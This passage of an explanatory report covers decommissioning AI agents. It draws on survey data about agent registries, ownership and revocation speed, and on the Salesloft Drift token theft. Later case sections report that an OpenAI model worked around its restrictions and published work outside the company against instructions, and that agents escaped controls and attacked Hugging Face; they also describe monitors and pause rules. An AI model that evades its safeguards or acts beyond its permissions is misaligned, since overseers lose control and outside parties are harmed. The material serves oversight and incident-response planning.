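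The replacement should not automatically inherit everything the invoice agent left open. Its approval covers matching invoices, whereas deciding whether to accept a supplier's offer may need a person. For each open item, the sponsor can name somebody who knows the work and has the authority to complete it:

| Open item | Decision | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 30 queued bookings | Remove them from the queue and compare them with the orders before booking them again | Accounts clerk |
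| Monthly reminder to suppliers | Delete the job and set it up again in the new software if it is still useful | Engineer |
| 2% discount until Friday | Accept or refuse it | Finance director |
| 10 scans with the document-reading agent | Cancel them if the purchasing department does not need them | Purchasing department |
| 2 scans with the translation agency | Ask for the results or confirmation that the agency has deleted them | Security reviewer |
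| Promise to pay a supplier by Friday | Check the invoice and pay it if it is correct | Accounts clerk |

The people named in the last column have to accept their tasks, because they may not have read the table. Until they do, the head of accounts, as the agent's sponsor, remains responsible for those tasks. She should also tell each supplier waiting for an answer whom to contact, starting with the one whose discount ends on Friday.

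## How well do organisations do this in practice?

To retire the invoice agent in an orderly way, the company needs a registry entry for it, a person responsible for it and a procedure for removing it. According to recent surveys, about half of organisations keep some kind of registry of their agents, but only about a fifth have a formal procedure for removing them.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit association that promotes good practice in computer security, has published the most detailed figures. They come from four online surveys of IT and security professionals, and a security company paid for each one:

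| Sponsor | What the sponsor sells | Responses | Survey period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis Security | Identity security for agents and other programs | 383 | August–September 2025 |
| Strata Identity | Software that links and manages identity systems | 285 | September–October 2025 |
| Token Security | Software that finds agents and controls their access | 418 | January 2026 |
| Aembit | Access control for agents and other programs | 228 | January 2026 |

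Every sponsor sells products that address problems its survey found. Token's survey, for example, found that unknown agents are common, and Token sells software that finds them. At least three of the sponsors (Oasis, Token and Aembit) also helped write the questions, though the association's own analysts interpreted the answers. The respondents came from organisations of various sizes and locations, but nothing suggests that they were a random sample. The figures are more useful for comparing weaknesses than as estimates for companies in general.

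### Registries and unknown agents

*The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that only 21% of respondents to the Strata survey had a registry that shows their agents in real time. Another 32% had records that lag behind, 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure.

Many organisations also spread their records over several systems. The registry was a custom or standalone database for 60%, the identity provider for 42%, an internal list of services for 34% and an outside agent platform for 17%. These figures total well over 100%, so some organisations must keep more than one registry. An administrator who marks the invoice agent as retired in one registry may leave it active in another.

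Even a real-time registry contains only the agents that people have registered or software has found. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 82% of respondents to the Token survey had discovered at least one agent or automated workflow in the past year that security or IT staff had not known about. For 41%, this had happened more than once.

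The press release turns this result into a stronger claim, that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents in their environments. But companies can register or remove agents once they discover them, so the figure doesn't measure how many unknown agents are running now. The figure also depends on how hard companies look. A company that never searches might find nothing and appear to have better control of its agents than one that searches every week.

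The Cloud Security Alliance also sees a contradiction between the 82% of respondents who had found an agent they had missed and the 68% who were highly confident that they could see their agents. Some of this confidence may be justified, since a company with good search tools will find more unknown agents. Even so, at least half of all respondents must be in both groups.

Respondents most often found these agents in internal automation or scripting tools (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%), followed by office software with built-in automation (40%) and developers' own workflows (40%). Employees can build agents in all these places without buying anything, so a company that reviews only new purchases would probably miss those agents.

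### Responsible people

In the Aembit survey (Baron, 2026, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*), 28% of respondents said the security department mainly decides how agents log in and what they can access. This was the most common answer, followed by software development (21%), IT (19%) and the identity team (9%). A further 9% said there was no clear owner.

Different organisations give the job of managing agents' identity and access to different departments. Baron's conclusion that no single team owns the job is therefore true of the respondents as a group, but it doesn't show that most organisations have left the job to nobody. In the Oasis survey, however, 51% named a lack of clear ownership or accountability as one of their most significant problems, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities*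 (2026).

Both results could be accurate, since a security department may be in charge of agents in general while nobody is responsible for a particular one. The most useful figure here would be the share of agents with a named sponsor, but the published results do not include it. The closest figures show whom Baron's respondents hold responsible when an agent does something unintended. The business or product owner, whose role most resembles a sponsor's, was named by 18%, while 28% named security or IT staff, 25% named developers, and 15% were unsure.

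Responsibility is also hard to trace when agents share accounts. In Baron's survey, 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for their agents, 31% let agents work under an employee's identity, and only 36% gave agents identities of their own. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

According to Baron's summary, 68% of organisations also cannot clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The detailed results show that this group includes everyone who did not choose "very clearly", so some of them may be able to do it fairly well. In the more precise Strata survey, 28% of respondents could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in all environments, and 46% could only in some.

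Organisations also require human approval less often for granting permissions than for some single actions, even though one careless grant can allow thousands of later actions. In the Strata survey, 69% required a person to approve access to sensitive data, 68% required it for changes to systems, and 51% required it for granting permissions.

### Removal procedures

Organisations pay more attention to managing agents in use than to retiring them. In the Token survey, 68% of respondents reviewed agents' permissions and 59% clearly documented what each agent was for. But only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and only 19% were highly confident that they retired agents fully (Cloud Security Alliance, *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, 2026).

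Similarly, 78% of organisations in the Oasis survey had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities, which leaves about 22% with one. The agreement between the two samples makes both figures more credible, although the same association ran both surveys. The Oasis figure also combines creation with removal, so a company with rules for only one is hard to classify.

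A company without a formal process can still remove an agent properly. The engineer who built the invoice agent probably remembers the nightly job and the local account in the accounting system. This can fail when the engineer has left, or when the company has to remove 50 agents in a week. Few organisations could rely on software instead. Only 14% of respondents to the Oasis survey had fully automated the creation and removal of AI identities, while 27% did everything by hand.

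### How quickly organisations can stop an agent

Baron also reports how confident respondents were that they could rapidly revoke the access of an agent that behaved unexpectedly or maliciously. Of the respondents, 29% were very confident, 35% moderately confident, 20% slightly confident and 10% not confident, while 6% were unsure. These answers are weaker evidence than a test would be, and "rapidly" could mean seconds to one person and hours to another.

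Organisations' methods also differ in how much they achieve. About half (49%) can disable the agent's identity, and the same share revoke its session tokens. Shutting down the machine or other computing environment the agent runs in, as 42% do, ends its current work but leaves its permissions in place. For 21%, the only method is for a person to review the case and intervene, and 7% have no clear method.

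When an agent exceeds its scope, only 11% of the Token survey's respondents block the action automatically, while 38% require a person's approval and 24% require a log entry.

In the Oasis survey, 24% of organisations took more than 24 hours to replace or revoke a credential after a possible exposure. An intruder could use the credential during that delay, and an agent that makes 100 calls a minute could make 144,000 calls in 24 hours.

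ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), a larger poll, reports that 56% of respondents could not say how long their organisation would need to halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA is a professional association for people who audit, govern and secure computer systems. It sells training and qualifications in AI, so it too benefits if organisations feel unprepared.

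In a poll by ISACA (2026), 32% of respondents believed they could halt an AI system within an hour, but only 12% had a documented shutdown process that their organisation tests regularly. The poll covers AI systems in general, including ones that only produce text. Some respondents were auditors, who might not know about a procedure that their colleagues in operations use, so the 56% may partly reflect who answered.

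Companies can measure how quickly they cut off an agent's access instead of estimating it. The manufacturing company could create a harmless test agent, give it access to the same systems as the invoice agent, disable it without warning and record when each system first refuses its requests. If the shared document-reading agent still accepts requests from the test agent an hour later, the company has found a fault that a questionnaire would probably have missed.

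When choosing what would most help them use more agents safely, 52% of Baron's respondents picked a real-time view of agents' actions and 45% picked a clear separation between agents' and people's identities. Only 24% picked an immediate way to stop or revoke an agent. This order makes sense, because staff can stop an agent only if they know about it and can tell it apart from other users.

### What developers disclose

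A company that buys an agent also depends on what the developer has documented. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents, 13 of which were business platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. It recorded 45 facts about each agent, including whether it had an emergency stop, how users could monitor it and which actions needed approval.

No public information was found for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or about 17%. The gaps were most common in entries on safety and on how agents interact with other systems. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 were blank. Interaction with other systems also matters for removal, because a website or supplier has to identify an agent before blocking it.

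An entry of "none found" doesn't prove that a feature is missing. Staufer and colleagues used a separate label, "none", for features they had confirmed were absent. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

A documented emergency stop may not work. Staufer and colleagues compiled their index from public documents, demonstrations and developers' replies, and did not test how the agents behaved. Khan tested six agent frameworks and found that no stop control worked fully, so buyers have good reason to test an agent's emergency stop before relying on it. For platforms on which customers build their own agents, the index describes the most capable version a customer could readily set up, so a company's own agent may have different controls.

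### The Salesloft Drift case

The theft of data through Drift in August 2025 shows how difficult it is to withdraw one product's access to many companies' systems. Drift is an AI chat product for company websites, owned by the software company Salesloft. Customers could connect it to other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift used OAuth tokens for these connections, so anyone who stole the tokens could read the records too.

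Salesloft later confirmed that attackers had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The attackers had begun copying data from customers' Salesforce systems by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce because the tokens were valid.

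On 20 August, Salesloft announced a security issue in Drift. It said it had revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*. But Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the alert urged customers to re-authenticate those connections to invalidate their existing tokens. It might have been unclear whether the old tokens had already stopped working or customers had to re-authenticate first.

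The alert also didn't mention that somebody had already stolen tokens. Customers could therefore have thought the request was routine maintenance and seen little reason to search their records for a theft. Google published its warning on 26 August, six days after the alert. Salesloft had acted 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last known one.

The first response also covered too few connections. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports that the attackers had used stolen tokens on 9 August to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, which customers had connected through a feature called Drift Email. The known scope of the theft grew to include these only after the first reports about Salesforce. The companies then divided the work as follows:

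| Who | What they withdrew | What this left open |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft and Salesforce | Drift's tokens for Salesforce; the Drift app in Salesforce's marketplace | Connections to other services |
| Google | The affected mailbox tokens; the link between Workspace and Drift | Credentials at services that Google does not run |
| Each customer | Tokens, keys and other credentials for every other app connected to Drift | Data that the attackers had already copied |

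Salesloft could not complete this work alone, because a credential remains valid until the service it gives access to stops accepting it. Salesloft could cut Drift's connection to Salesforce, but if a customer had created a key in another program and pasted it into Drift, only that customer or the program's provider could cancel it. Wiz therefore advised customers to treat every token in or connected to Drift as possibly compromised, and to replace the credentials for all connected apps, including Salesforce.

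After replacing the credentials, customers still had to find out what the attackers had taken. According to McDermott, some affected companies believed the attackers wanted contact details and customer-support information for later attacks. For instance, a support record could contain a password that a customer had sent to a technician. That password would still work after every Drift token had expired, so the company would also have to warn the people named in its records.

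The same could happen to the manufacturing company if somebody broke into the translation agency. The agency could disable its agent and tell the company, but the company would not know which other keys its purchasing department had given the agency over the years. The company could start by checking the list of tools in the registration record.

The Drift case differs from the removal of a faulty agent because the attackers used credentials that belonged to an AI product, and the reports do not describe the chatbot itself as misbehaving. The case provides strong evidence about how revocation works across several companies, but little evidence about how an agent responds when it loses access.

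### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

AI developers sometimes have to withdraw models from their own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes one such case, involving a model that can work alone on a task for very long periods. OpenAI gave staff limited access and monitored their use. The model sometimes worked around restrictions to complete its tasks, a problem that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI then paused internal access.

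The pause resembled the suspension of an agent, but on a larger scale, because it applied to a model that could run many separate tasks. OpenAI describes it as a decision by the company, without naming a person or committee that made it. OpenAI also does not give the dates of the first warning and the pause, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the model kept its access after somebody noticed a problem.

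Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It built a monitor that examines a session as a whole, because a series of steps can have a forbidden result even if each step looks harmless. It also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with new safeguards in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. Based on these results, it restored limited access under continued monitoring.

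The test was sensible because it used real failures, but OpenAI does not say how many replays it ran or what share of actions the monitor caught. It also notes that the model might not attempt the same action in every replay. OpenAI designed the safeguards, ran the test and judged how serious the remaining failures were, and the account mentions no outside reviewer. By 20 July, several weeks after the return, the company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

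Under the conditions for the model's return, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user when it detects a possible problem, and the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This is a weak point because the user, who knows the task best, also wants it finished. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious, which caused unnecessary interruptions that it has been trying to reduce. If most alarms are false, users may dismiss them out of habit, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did with permission requests.

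The pause could not undo one incident in which the model published some of its work outside the company, which its instructions did not allow. OpenAI quickly withdrew the material, but other people had already used it in their own work.

OpenAI changed its emergency procedure after agents escaped their controls and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Staff have to pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

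This rule is useful because it sets out in advance what happens if staff are uncertain, but it still relies on people to act in time. OpenAI says it wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic.

### Telling the owner of an affected system

A case involving OpenAI and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, raises a different problem. The portal was accessed in June 2026, and OpenAI discovered this in August. The Australian government was not informed until 10 September, and the company admitted it in October.

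The government therefore learned of the access 10 to 14 weeks after it happened. Much of that time passed before OpenAI knew, and better monitoring would have shortened that part of the delay. The government then found out 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did, depending on the date of the discovery in August.

A developer can stop its own agent without telling anyone, but it needs the portal operator's help to finish the investigation. The operator has its own logs and knows which records are sensitive. It can also close the route the agent used, in case somebody else finds it. The developer should therefore notify the operator as soon as it has good evidence of access, even if it cannot yet explain what happened, and send the details later.

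### Speed, authority and completeness

The three cases differ most in who had the authority to act:

| Case | Speed | Authority | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Salesforce connections cut 12 days after the first known theft | Divided among Salesloft, Salesforce, Google and each customer | Mailbox connections found later; copied data beyond recall |
| OpenAI's long-running model | No dates for the first warning or the pause | OpenAI alone | Internal access paused; published work already in use elsewhere |
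| Medicare portal | 10 to 14 weeks from the access to the government's notification | OpenAI for its own systems, the government for the portal | Depended on the government learning of the access |

OpenAI could pause its model with one decision because it controlled both the model and its employees' access to it. No single company could do that in the Drift case. Salesloft knew the most about its product, but Google had to close the mailbox connections and customers had to replace their other keys. A company that uses agents from outside suppliers should expect its incidents to resemble the Drift case.

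These cases are too few, and too many of their dates are missing, to show which organisation was fastest. Companies could make such comparisons possible by recording when the problem began, when somebody noticed it, when each system refused the agent and when each affected outsider was told. For Drift, the problem began on 8 August, and customers who relied on Google's public warning were told on 26 August. A company that recorded only the revocation on 20 August would miss the next six days, when those customers did not know they had anything to investigate.
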